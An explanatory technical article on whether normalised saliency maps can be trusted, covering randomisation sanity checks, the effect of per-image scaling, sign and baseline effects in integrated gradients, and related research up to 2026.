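# Whether normalised saliency maps can be trusted when raw magnitudes differ between trained and untrained models

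## Saliency maps and what per-image normalisation removes

A saliency map is a picture that marks which parts of an input a machine learning model's output depends on. Most work on saliency maps concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take in a photograph and return a score for each of several classes, such as "cat" or "automobile". The map covers the same area as the photograph, and its brightest parts are the pixels that counted most towards the score of one chosen class. People use these maps to debug models, to check whether a model relies on the wrong cue, and sometimes to justify a prediction to its user. For example, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, describe a network that predicts a medical condition from a scan, where a map could show the doctor which part of the image contributed to the prediction.

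The raw values in a saliency map can be large or tiny, but plotting code normally hides this by stretching each map to fill the available range of colours. An untrained network's map can therefore look as strong as a trained network's, even if its raw values are a thousand times smaller. Researchers disagree about how much this matters.

### Trained networks, untrained networks and logits

A neural network performs many simple arithmetic steps whose result depends on adjustable numbers, most of them called weights. ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, has 11,689,512 of these numbers. As Birchfield explains in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the weights start random, and training repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures how wrong the outputs are, uses calculus to find how each weight affects the error, and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces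 it.

An untrained model is a network of the same architecture (the same layers and connections) whose weights are still random. It turns a photograph into scores that shift when the pixels change, so a saliency method will return a map for it. But it has learned nothing from data, so there is no reason to expect its internal features to line up with the classes. Birchfield checked this on a small cat-versus-automobile task by measuring how often a test image's nearest neighbour, in a two-dimensional projection of the network's features, belonged to the same class. It did for 78% of images with the trained network and about 62% with the random one.

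The last layer of a classifier outputs one raw number per class, the logit, which can be positive or negative and has no fixed range. A function called softmax then turns the logits $S_1, S_2, \dots$ into probabilities:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

Saliency methods usually start from the logit rather than the probability. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses the logit in a related technique because the probability of a class can rise merely through a fall in the scores of the other classes.

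Choosing between the gradient of the logit and the gradient of the probability also affects the map's raw size. With two classes, a single logit $z$ is enough, and the probability is $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. By the chain rule, the gradient of the probability equals the gradient of the logit times $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$. That factor is 0.25 when $z = 0$ and about 0.000045 when $z = 10$, so a very confident network has a very small probability gradient. The factor is the same for every pixel, so it doesn't change the pattern of the map.

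### What the methods compute

An attribution is the number that a saliency method assigns to one input feature, such as a pixel, before any rescaling. The simplest attribution is the gradient, the derivative of the logit with respect to each pixel of the image $x$:

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}$$

A pixel gets a large value if a tiny change to it would move the logit a lot. For a linear model, $S_c(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the gradient is the list of weights $w$. Simonyan and colleagues justify using the gradient on deep networks by treating the network as roughly linear near one image.

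Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the pixel values, one by one:

$$E_{\text{grad}\odot\text{input}}(x) = x \odot \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}$$

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. In a linear model it splits the score exactly, giving pixel $i$ the share $w_i x_i$. It also gives zero to every pixel whose value is zero, whatever the model does with that pixel. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) notes that if 0 stands for black, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly recognises the ball.

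Both methods depend on the function's gradient at the image itself, which can be zero even for a feature that clearly mattered. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$, where $\text{ReLU}(u) = \max(0, u)$ is the most common nonlinear step in image networks. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, even though going from $x = 0$ to $x = 2$ changed the output from 0 to 1.

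Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$. The baseline is an input that stands for the absence of features, typically a black image. With $F$ for the output under study:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the one-variable example the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the attribution is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, which is exactly the change in the output. This holds in general. Integrated gradients satisfies completeness, meaning that the attributions sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline:

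$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

Completeness gives raw attributions the same unit as the output $F$. If $F$ is a logit, the attributions are in logits and sum to the change in that logit between the baseline and the input. The values of a plain gradient are not guaranteed to sum to this change.

Several other methods turn up throughout the literature:

- Guided Backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), is the gradient with an extra rule. On the way back through each ReLU unit it sets negative gradients to zero, on top of the zeros that inactive units produce anyway.
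- Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, works at a late convolutional layer instead of at the pixels. It averages the logit's gradient over each of the layer's feature maps, uses those averages as weights in a sum of the feature maps, and keeps the positive part. The result is coarse (14 by 14 in the networks they mention), and multiplying an enlarged copy by a Guided Backpropagation map gives Guided Grad-CAM.
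- SmoothGrad averages the maps from many noisy copies of one image, and it works on top of any gradient-based method. Smilkov and colleagues favour noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range and saw little change beyond 50 copies.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back layer by layer, dividing each neuron's share among its inputs according to what they contributed. Shrikumar and colleagues show that its basic form reduces to gradient times input when all activations are piecewise linear and the calculation includes the bias terms.

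Birchfield shows that such maps can locate a feature a network relies on. A network was trained on automobile pictures that all had a white 5-by-5 square in one corner, and on cat pictures that had none. It scored 98.0% on test images with the square and 63.0% on test images without it, so it had largely learned the square. On the images with the square, the peak of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the square every time, and the peak of the gradient map fell there 96% of the time. For a network trained without the square, both figures were 0%.

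That test needs only the position of the peak, which does not move when the map's values are stretched. Comparing two networks by eye needs more care. Selvaraju and colleagues report that lay users could pick out the stronger of two networks from their maps, even when both made identical predictions. Someone comparing maps this way could easily take brightness as evidence about the network, but brightness depends on the plotting code.

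### From attributions to a picture

The code first computes the raw attributions, three per pixel for a colour photograph (red, green and blue), and then merges them into one value. Simonyan and colleagues take the largest absolute value of the three, whereas Shrikumar and colleagues add them.

The next step, which is optional, is to take the absolute value. This removes the distinction between pixels that raise the score and pixels that lower it. Smilkov and colleagues found that it gave clearer maps on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They suggest that the sign depends on context in these photographs, since a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one would have opposite signs. They regard the sign as informative for handwritten digits, which are always white.

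Then the code rescales. Per-image normalisation means that it rescales each map by that map's own statistics, and three formulas cover most practice. Write $a_i$ for the attribution of pixel $i$ and $n$ for the number of pixels. Min-max scaling sends the smallest value to 0 and the largest to 1:

$$\frac{a_i - \min_j a_j}{\max_j a_j - \min_j a_j}$$

Division by the largest absolute value puts everything between −1 and 1:

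$$\frac{a_i}{\max_j |a_j|}$$

Division by the root of the second moment makes the average squared value equal to 1:

$$\frac{a_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_j a_j^2}}$$

Min-max scaling and division by the largest absolute value treat zero differently. For a map with the values (−0.2, 0, 0.6), min-max scaling gives (0, 0.25, 1), so the pixel with no attribution appears at a quarter of full brightness and the negative pixel appears black. Division by the largest absolute value gives (−0.33, 0, 1), which leaves zero unchanged. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) chose the root of the second moment over the more usual standard deviation because the standard deviation measures distance from the map's mean, which has no particular meaning for an explanation, while zero means "no contribution". They also distinguish scaling for display,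 which needs a bounded range, from scaling for numerical comparison, which does not. They reject the maximum for numerical comparison because it is too unstable.

Many plotting routines also cap outliers before rescaling. Gradient maps tend to contain a few pixels with far higher values than the rest, so Smilkov and colleagues cap values at the 99th percentile. They warn that without this step a map may end up "almost entirely black".

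The last step is to map the values to colours. Absolute values usually go on a scale from black to white. Signed values need a diverging scale, such as blue for negative, grey for zero and red for positive.

All three formulas return the same result for a map $a$ and for the map $ca$, where $c$ is any positive constant, because $c$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. Min-max scaling also cancels any constant added to every pixel. Per-image normalisation therefore removes raw magnitude, the overall size of the unscaled attributions, whether measured by a norm, a maximum or a sum. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) test saliency methods by comparing maps from trained and randomised networks. They acknowledge in a footnote that scaling maps to the range −1 to 1 usually hides the sum of integrated gradients, but they think this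 does not affect how people perceive the pictures.

### Four pixels, three models

Made-up numbers illustrate the loss. A trained model and two untrained models, A and B, each assign attributions to the same four pixels. A shared scale applies one colour range to all the maps, here by dividing every attribution by 0.8, the largest value in any map.

| Model | Raw attributions | After min-max scaling | On a shared scale |
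|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0 |
| Untrained A | 0.0008, 0.0004, 0.0002, 0 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0 | 0.001, 0.0005, 0.00025, 0 |
| Untrained B | 0, 0.0002, 0.0004, 0.0008 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 0, 0.00025, 0.0005, 0.001 |

After min-max scaling, A's map is identical to the trained model's, and B's map looks equally strong but runs in the opposite direction. On the shared scale, both untrained maps are almost black. The brightest pixel in either map reaches about a quarter of one grey level in an 8-bit image, which has 256 levels, so it rounds down to pure black.

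Suppose the numbers came from integrated gradients on a logit. By completeness, the trained model's logit rose by 1.4 between the baseline and the image, and each untrained model's logit rose by 0.0014. After min-max scaling, all three maps sum to 1.75, which doesn't measure the change in any model's logit.

Magnitude thus separates the trained model from both untrained ones but does not distinguish A from B. Pixel order separates A from B but does not distinguish A from the trained model, so neither measure can replace the other.

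### Scores for comparing two maps

Researchers who compare maps numerically use a similarity score. Write $u$ and $v$ for the two maps. Pearson correlation measures how closely the values follow a straight-line relationship:

$$r = \frac{\sigma_{uv}}{\sigma_u \sigma_v}$$

Here $\sigma_{uv}$ is the covariance of the two maps, and $\sigma_u$ and $\sigma_v$ are their standard deviations. Spearman correlation is the same formula applied to ranks, so that only the order of the pixels counts. Both run from −1 to 1. Cosine similarity measures the angle between the maps as vectors, without first subtracting their means:

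$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

SSIM, the structural similarity index, comes from image-quality research. It compares small patches of two images by their means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance:

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{2\mu_u\mu_v + C_1}{\mu_u^2 + \mu_v^2 + C_1} \cdot \frac{2\sigma_{uv} + C_2}{\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_v^2 + C_2}$$

The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend on the possible range of the values. Adebayo and colleagues use SSIM, Spearman correlation with and without absolute values, and the Pearson correlation between histograms of gradients, which summarise the edges in each map.

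Treating the four pixels as one patch, and the two constants as negligible, the scores against the trained map are:

| Score | Untrained A | Untrained B |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 1 | −1 |
| Pearson correlation | 1 | −0.94 |
| Cosine similarity | 1 | 0.19 |
| SSIM after min-max scaling | 1 | −0.94 |
| SSIM on the raw maps | about 0 | about 0 |

Cosine similarity cannot go below zero for B because none of the attributions is negative. Binder and colleagues examine a related measure, the mean squared difference between two maps after each is divided by its root second moment. Expanding the square shows that this equals $2 - 2\cos(u, v)$, which is 0 for A and 1.62 for B.

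Spearman, Pearson and cosine similarity ignore raw magnitude, because multiplying a map by a positive constant doesn't change them. SSIM is sensitive to magnitude, and on the raw maps it is almost zero even for A, whose pattern matches the trained map perfectly. An SSIM value is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers also state how they scaled the maps before computing it.

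## The view that a map surviving randomisation does not explain the model

Adebayo and colleagues argue that a saliency map can help debug a network only if it depends on the network's weights, because the weights encode what the network has learned and determine how well it does on new images. If the map looks the same after an engineer replaces all the weights with random numbers, people cannot use it to distinguish a working network from a ruined one, and it can hardly show what is wrong with a network that is only slightly broken.

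The argument applies whatever the raw attributions were. People use a saliency map to find where in the image the evidence lies, and raw magnitude does not show this. If the attributions shrank a thousandfold but every bright spot stayed in place, an engineer would know that the network had changed but not which pixels it now relies on.

Every saliency method produces the same maps after some changes to the model or the data, and users should reject the method for any task where those changes matter. If a map stayed the same after someone randomly reassigned the diagnoses in a set of CT scans and retrained the network, it would explain nothing about the link between a scan and its correct diagnosis. Adebayo and colleagues allow that a method that ignores the weights might still suit a task that only requires knowing the architecture, but debugging requires more than that.

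As an extreme case, Adebayo and colleagues used an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model. On photographs of a junco (a small bird), some corn and a terrier, its output looked strikingly like several saliency maps for Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier. The closest matches were Guided Backpropagation and its variants. The outline of a terrier falls on the terrier, so a viewer who expects an explanation to highlight the dog may accept a picture made without any classifier. But resemblance alone is weak evidence that a map doesn't depend on the model. As one of the paper's conference reviewers pointed out, neural networks do process edges, so a faithful map might well contain them. Testing whether a map depends on the model requires changing the model while keeping the image the same.

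### Overwriting the weights

The parameter randomisation test does exactly that. In its cascading form it runs as follows:

1. Compute the map for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one that outputs the logits, with random numbers.
3. Compute the map for the same image again and score its similarity to the original.
4. Randomise the next layer down as well, and repeat until every layer is random.

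The last comparison is between the trained model and a fully untrained one. In another form of the test, the experimenter randomises a single layer and leaves the others trained, to see how much the map depends on that layer.

The network stops being a useful classifier at step 2. Its lower layers still compute the features they learned, but random top weights combine those features into meaningless class scores. If a method explains the class score, its map should therefore change from the first step onward.

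Adebayo and colleagues ran the cascade on Inception v3, in 17 steps, and on two smaller networks, a convolutional network and a multilayer perceptron (in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer). They trained the smaller networks on the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small clothing pictures of Fashion MNIST. On the digits, the convolutional network reached 99.2% test accuracy and the perceptron 98.7%. They drew the new weights from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

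The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network was randomised, so both methods pass. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail. Their maps did not change on any architecture or dataset, however much of the network was randomised, and barely changed when only a single layer was. For a network that estimates children's ages from skeletal X-rays, the Guided Backpropagation maps before and after full randomisation were virtually indistinguishable.

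The conclusions about Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM are less certain than the rest. On Inception v3, the SSIM curve for Grad-CAM was at the top of the plot, beside the curves for the two methods that failed. A reviewer of the submitted paper also suspected an error in the Guided Grad-CAM maps, because they looked pixel-for-pixel identical to the Guided Backpropagation maps. They were non-zero in a corner where Grad-CAM was zero, although Guided Grad-CAM is the product of the other two maps and should be zero there too.

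Integrated gradients and gradient times input neither clearly pass nor clearly fail the randomisation test. The bird in their maps remained recognisable after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomised, and the maps stayed similar to the originals as measured by SSIM and the Spearman correlation between absolute values. But the Spearman correlation between signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Many pixels had switched between counting for the class and counting against it, while the pattern of large and small magnitudes survived. Adebayo and colleagues take this as a warning against judging maps by eye.

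Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) stated the finding more broadly in an earlier workshop version of the work, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. They concluded that untrained networks produce maps similar to those of trained ones, without singling out particular methods. They compared maps for 200 images per dataset, using only rank correlation. Even the plain gradient, which changed the most, stayed fairly consistent until the randomisation approached the lower layers. The later paper adds SSIM, separate scores with and without signs, and a second kind of test, partly in response to Sundararajan and Taly's objections to how the workshop version drew and scored its maps.

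### Training on shuffled labels

Random networks aren't used in practice, so the second kind of test compares two trained ones. In the label randomisation test, the experimenter shuffles the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 may be labelled 7, and trains the same architecture on them. The networks in the 2018 experiments reached over 95% accuracy on these shuffled training sets. Because the labels no longer depended on the images, the networks could only memorise them, and they did no better than guessing on test images. The experimenter then compares these networks' saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels, using the same test images.

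On MNIST and Fashion MNIST, the gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. The Guided Backpropagation maps changed visibly this time, but they still gave positive attributions to most of the digit, so a map from the memorising network would look plausible. With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the signs changed again, but the shape of the digit stayed clear. Adebayo and colleagues think an analyst could easily mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

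One reviewer was not fully convinced by this test, because the features that help a network memorise an image may also help it classify the image. Two networks could then use the same pixels for different purposes, and a method that correctly highlighted those pixels in both would fail the test. The reviewer still expected some difference between the maps, so an unchanged map remains suspicious, but it is weaker evidence against the method than in the parameter test, which removes what the model has learned.

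### Why untrained networks give convincing maps

Adebayo and colleagues propose two causes. One is convolution, the operation in which a network slides a small filter over the image and computes a weighted sum at every position. They analyse a network with a single random 3-by-3 filter $w$, followed by ReLU and a sum over all positions:

$$l(x) = \sum_{i,j} \text{ReLU}\big((w * x)_{ij}\big)$$

Write $a_{ij} = 1$ where the filter's output is positive and $a_{ij} = 0$ elsewhere. Each pixel away from the border contributes to nine filter outputs, once through each weight, and ReLU passes the gradient on only from the positive ones. So the gradient at a pixel is

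$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km}$$

The filter weights are the same everywhere, so the gradient varies only with the pattern of nine ones and zeros around each pixel. In a uniform patch of the image, all nine values are the same and the gradient is constant. Near an edge, the pattern usually differs and the gradient changes.

A one-dimensional version with made-up numbers shows the effect. Take the weights −1, 0.5 and 1, so that the filter's output at position $i$ is $-x_{i+1} + 0.5x_i + x_{i-1}$, and a strip that is dark on the left and bright on the right, continuing in the same way beyond both ends:

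| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Filter output | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.7 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Output positive? | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Without any training, the gradient is 0.5 in both flat stretches, despite their different brightness, and differs only around the step. Multiplying all three weights by 0.001 would not change the sign of any output, so the gradient would keep its pattern but shrink by a factor of a thousand. Per-image normalisation would then restore the original map.

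One reviewer called this analysis "rather hand wavy" and was not persuaded that edges must appear. That is fair, because a filter with only positive weights has a positive output wherever the image isn't black, and its gradient shows no edge. Another reviewer argued that a one-layer convolutional network is a combination of edge detection and local pooling, so edges in its map may describe it correctly. This seems right too, but someone looking at the map still cannot tell whether an edge is there because of training or because of the architecture.

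Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) prove a stronger result for Guided Backpropagation in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. In a random three-layer convolutional network with enough filters, the normalised map is approximately the input image, whichever class is being explained. This happens because, under the method's extra rule, it adds up, using only positive coefficients, the filters that respond to each patch of the image. A filter responds only if it points in broadly the same direction as the patch, so everything except that direction averages out and the sum reproduces the patch. The plain gradient uses coefficients of both signs, which cancel, and the theorem gives random noise. For 3-by-3 filters on a colour image, on the order of a thousand filters is enough to bring the error below 0.1. Nie and colleagues find that extra depth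 barely changes these results.

The other cause is multiplication by the input. Gradient times input does this directly, and integrated gradients does roughly the same. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied each of a set of ImageNet images by two unrelated random vectors in place of gradients and compared the two products. The image dominated both, even though the random vectors differed drastically. They conclude that such methods may mostly return the input when the gradient is noisy.

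A short calculation explains why the absolute pattern survives and the signs do not. Let the pixel values $X$ be non-negative, and let the two random gradients be independent standard normal numbers. The Pearson correlation between the absolute values of the two products is then

$$r = \frac{\tfrac{2}{\pi}\,\text{Var}(X)}{E[X^2] - \tfrac{2}{\pi}\,E[X]^2}$$

If a fifth of the pixels are white and the rest black, roughly as in a handwritten digit, $r$ is about 0.58. If brightness is spread evenly between black and white, $r$ is about 0.30. The signed products have zero correlation in both cases, because each random gradient is as likely to be negative as positive. Taking absolute values therefore produces a sizeable correlation between two maps that share only the image.

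The gap between 0.58 and 0.30 is also consistent with what a reviewer of the submitted version observed, that the effect appeared mainly on MNIST, whose images have large black areas. The reviewer attributed this to the special role of zero in these methods, which also keeps them from highlighting a black ball on a white background.

### The footnote on scaling

All the pictures in these comparisons had been normalised to the range −1 to 1. Adebayo and colleagues defend this in the footnote already mentioned, arguing that the properties the scaling hides "will not affect the manner in which the output visualizations are perceived".

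This view is right about what viewers can see, almost by definition, but only when each map is normalised separately. A shared scale would make the difference in magnitude visible, as in the four-pixel example.

The 2018 paper didn't test the claim on viewers. A follow-up by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, came closer. Its 54 participants saw dog photographs with a classifier's predictions and maps, and rated whether a company should sell the classifier. They firmly rejected a network with a random top layer because it predicted the wrong breeds, and rarely because of the maps. The maps came from the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, so even a method that passes the parameter test gave these users little help. They may have known dogs too well to need a map, a caveat noted in the study.

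The footnote's argument does not apply to the attribution values themselves. By completeness, integrated gradients on a randomised network sum to the change in that network's own logit, which will generally differ from the change in the trained network's logit. The signs of the attributions also change, and the plot hides this only when the plotting code takes absolute values. The bird's survival in the integrated gradients map therefore shows that the picture is a poor guide to the weights, but not that the attributions are independent of them.

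For other methods, restoring the magnitude would recover very little. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) studies methods that replace the gradient with a modified backward rule, including several versions of LRP. One common rule passes only positive relevance from layer to layer, which amounts to multiplying by a series of non-negative matrices. With each multiplication, the direction of the result depends less on the starting vector. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but multiplying each three times by the matrix with rows (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) gives (0.504, 0.496) and (0.496, 0.504).

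In the limit, the product has the form $c\gamma^T$, and for any vector $v$ arriving from the top layer

$$c\gamma^T v = \lambda c$$

The top layer, which decides the class, can then affect only the single number $\lambda$, and normalisation removes the size of $\lambda$. On VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier, the maps explaining "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" for one photograph were nearly identical once normalised. Sixt and colleagues found this kind of insensitivity to later layers in every modified method they tested except DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative contributions mix.

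The 2018 view holds even for the raw values under the positive-only rule. Each layer passes down all the relevance it receives, so the raw map sums to the logit. Undoing the normalisation would reveal the logit, which the network outputs anyway, but the maps for the cat and the spaniel would still have the same pattern. Integrated gradients differ because they use the true gradient, which doesn't collapse to one pattern for different classes, and their signs change as soon as the top layers are randomised.

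### The test in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still routinely run the parameter test from the 2018 experiments. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it as a measure of fidelity to the model, with versions that randomise all weights at once, single layers, or layers in sequence from either end. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls both randomisation tests necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass them and still be useless for a practical task.

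The criterion for passing varies a good deal between studies. *LAYER* (2025), a study of low back pain, requires a significant drop in average saliency magnitude after randomisation, whereas the 2018 approach normalised magnitude away and looked at the pattern. Untrained model A from the four-pixel example would easily pass the *LAYER* test, despite its identical pattern. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten randomly chosen layers and measures change as one minus the absolute correlation. A map whose signs have all flipped then counts as unchanged, so the sign changes that mattered so much in 2018 can go undetected.

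*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduces a masking method whose maps can resemble the output of an edge detector, so it compares masks from a trained network with masks from fully randomised networks on 100 ImageNet images. The masks had a Pearson correlation of 0.278, and the regions they selected shared about 4% of their combined area. These figures are low, but without a comparison between two random networks it is hard to say how much of the 0.278 comes from the image alone. The result can also depend on the choice of score. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one type of map kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 after randomisation, even though its rankings of image patches before and after were slightly negatively correlated.

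Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026), in *GNN-VIEW*, include the missing control. They compute attributions for a weather forecasting network, then randomise all its weights with five different seeds. They compare the trained network's attributions with those of the random networks, and the random networks' attributions with one another. They use Pearson rather than Spearman correlation because most attributions in their model are almost zero, which would artificially inflate a rank correlation. For the forecasts they examined during Hurricane Laura, the trained network's integrated gradients always correlated less with the random networks' attributions than the random networks' attributions did with one another, and the spatial pattern had almost nothing in common with the input. Tests on 100 further forecasts gave consistent results, and gradient times input did about as well.

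Two methods whose maps barely changed under randomisation on bird photographs and digits therefore do respond to training in the forecasting model. The 2018 result for them was partly due to the images used. A forecast at one location draws on a small part of the globe, and a map concentrated there cannot simply copy the whole input. A result for integrated gradients on one kind of data shouldn't be applied to another without rerunning the test.

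*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the comparison with random networks beyond saliency maps. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper collects reports of several other techniques producing plausible explanations for random networks. These techniques include probes (small classifiers that read information off a network's internal activations) and methods that search for the circuit behind a behaviour. The paper proposes treating the random network as a null hypothesis, so that a result counts only if it clearly exceeds what the same analysis gives for that network. Researchers can also randomise a single block or use a partly trained network as the null, to test which part of the training an explanation depends on.

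## The view that normalisation hides a real difference between the models

In the randomisation tests, the pictures from integrated gradients barely changed, but the signs of the attributions changed almost at once. In *A Note About*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) blame the pictures' apparent insensitivity on how the experimenters processed the attributions. They were replying to the workshop version of the tests and are not neutral, since they are two of the three inventors of integrated gradients.

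Their claim is narrow. They examine only integrated gradients and only MNIST, though they expect similar problems with other methods and datasets. They do not try to show that the maps are trustworthy, only that the workshop experiments failed to show the opposite. They repeated the cascading randomisation on a convolutional network with three hidden layers, used a black image as the baseline, and averaged the Spearman correlation over 50 images. The result depended heavily on what they did to the attributions before ranking them:

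| Attributions compared | Correlation with the trained network's map after randomisation |
|---|---|
| Absolute values, all pixels | nearly 1 |
| Absolute values, non-black pixels only | about 0.42 |
| Signed values, all pixels | 0 |

### Evidence for and against a class

The workshop experiments used absolute values for all pixels, which treats evidence for a class the same as evidence against it. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the correlation fell to 0.

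They also redrew the maps with positive and negative attributions in separate colour channels. Parts of a handwritten 8 flipped from positive to negative as the randomisation went on. The trained network's attributions covered whole strokes, while those of the randomised networks looked disjointed.

This is enough to refute the claim that the attributions ignore the weights, but it matters less for someone looking at a photograph. *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions* (Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up on how to draw attributions, observes that negative attributions often lie right beside positive ones, on the two sides of the same edge. If randomisation swaps the two sides, the signed correlation collapses but the outline stays in place. The paper suggests showing experts both signs at first and hiding the negative attributions if they turn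 out to be mostly redundant.

### Shared zeros

The near-perfect correlation on all pixels has a simpler cause. Integrated gradients include the factor $x_i - x'_i$, so a pixel that equals its baseline value gets zero whatever the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls this property "missingness" and uses an example to show how much attributions depend on the baseline. For the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1), the baseline (0, 0) gives the attributions (½, ½), but the baseline (1, 0) gives (0, 1). With the second baseline, the first feature gets zero because it equals its baseline value, even though the function depends on it.

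Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. With a black baseline, these pixels get zero attribution from every network, trained or not, so any two networks' maps of the same image agree exactly on most pixels.

To see what this does to a rank correlation, Sundararajan and Taly took pairs of random positive vectors with 784 entries, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, and set more and more of the same positions to zero in both. With half the positions at zero, the Spearman correlation was already above 0.8. A formula for long vectors gives the same picture. If a share $p$ of the positions is zero in both vectors and the other values are independent, then

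$$\rho = \frac{3p}{3p + (1-p)^2}$$

This is 0.86 for $p = 0.5$ and 0.98 for $p = 0.8$. All the zeros tie for the lowest rank, and every pixel of the digit ranks above them in both maps. The score mostly measures agreement about which pixels belong to the digit, which is determined by the image alone.

Keeping the signs also removes this effect, which is why the signed correlation reached 0 even with all the black pixels included. Zeros then rank in the middle, between the negative and positive values. If a random network's attributions are evenly split between the two signs, a non-zero pixel is as likely to rank high as low.

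Shared zeros are a good explanation for MNIST but a poor one for most photographs, which contain few pure black pixels. With 5% shared zeros, the formula gives a correlation of only 0.14, so we need another explanation for why the bird persists in the ImageNet maps.

### Why the correlation stops at 0.42

On the non-black pixels alone, the correlation of absolute values dropped sharply once the output layer was random, but it levelled off well above zero, again because both maps are multiplied by the same image. Sundararajan and Taly multiplied one image by two random vectors and found a correlation of 0.424 between the products, with a 99% confidence interval from 0.413 to 0.437. The trained network's map is therefore about as similar to a randomised network's map as these two products are to each other.

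A simple case shows where the number could come from. Suppose that half the pixels in a digit are fully white, that the other half have a fifth of that brightness, and that the random gradients follow a normal distribution. A white pixel then gets a larger absolute attribution than a dim one with probability

$$q = 1 - \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan(0.2) \approx 0.874$$

and the Spearman correlation between the two absolute maps is $3(q - \tfrac{1}{2})^2 \approx 0.42$. The close match is luck, since real digits have many shades of grey. But the example shows that the correlation comes from differences in brightness within the digit. If all its pixels were equally bright, $q$ would be ½ and the correlation would be 0.

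In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021), Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the factor $x_i - x'_i$. They randomised an Inception network from the top down and compared integrated gradients with and without the factor. Without it, the maps looked random from the third randomised layer onwards, and their SSIM with the original map was almost half that of the full version. The signed Spearman correlation was close to zero for both versions after the first randomisation step.

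They then tested BERT, a language model trained to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative. Even the full version changed under randomisation, with a median cosine similarity near zero. A word enters the model as a long list of numbers without the spatial structure of an image, and the attributions for those numbers partly cancel when added into one value per word. The lasting outline therefore comes more from the images than from the method.

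Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing maps with and without the multiplier. If it is dropped altogether, the attributions no longer sum to the change in the output. The multiplier also belongs in the attribution because a pixel far from its baseline value has made a larger change to the input. But a viewer cannot tell how much of a bright pixel's attribution comes from the network and how much from the photograph.

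### The sums under the maps

Colouring attributions by sign does not restore their magnitude. Sundararajan and Taly point out that scaling each map's minimum to 0 and its maximum to 255, as they still do, destroys this information, so they print the sum of the raw attributions under each map. By completeness, this sum approximates the difference between the logits for the image and a black image. As they randomised more of the network, the score for the original label dropped and the sum approached 0.

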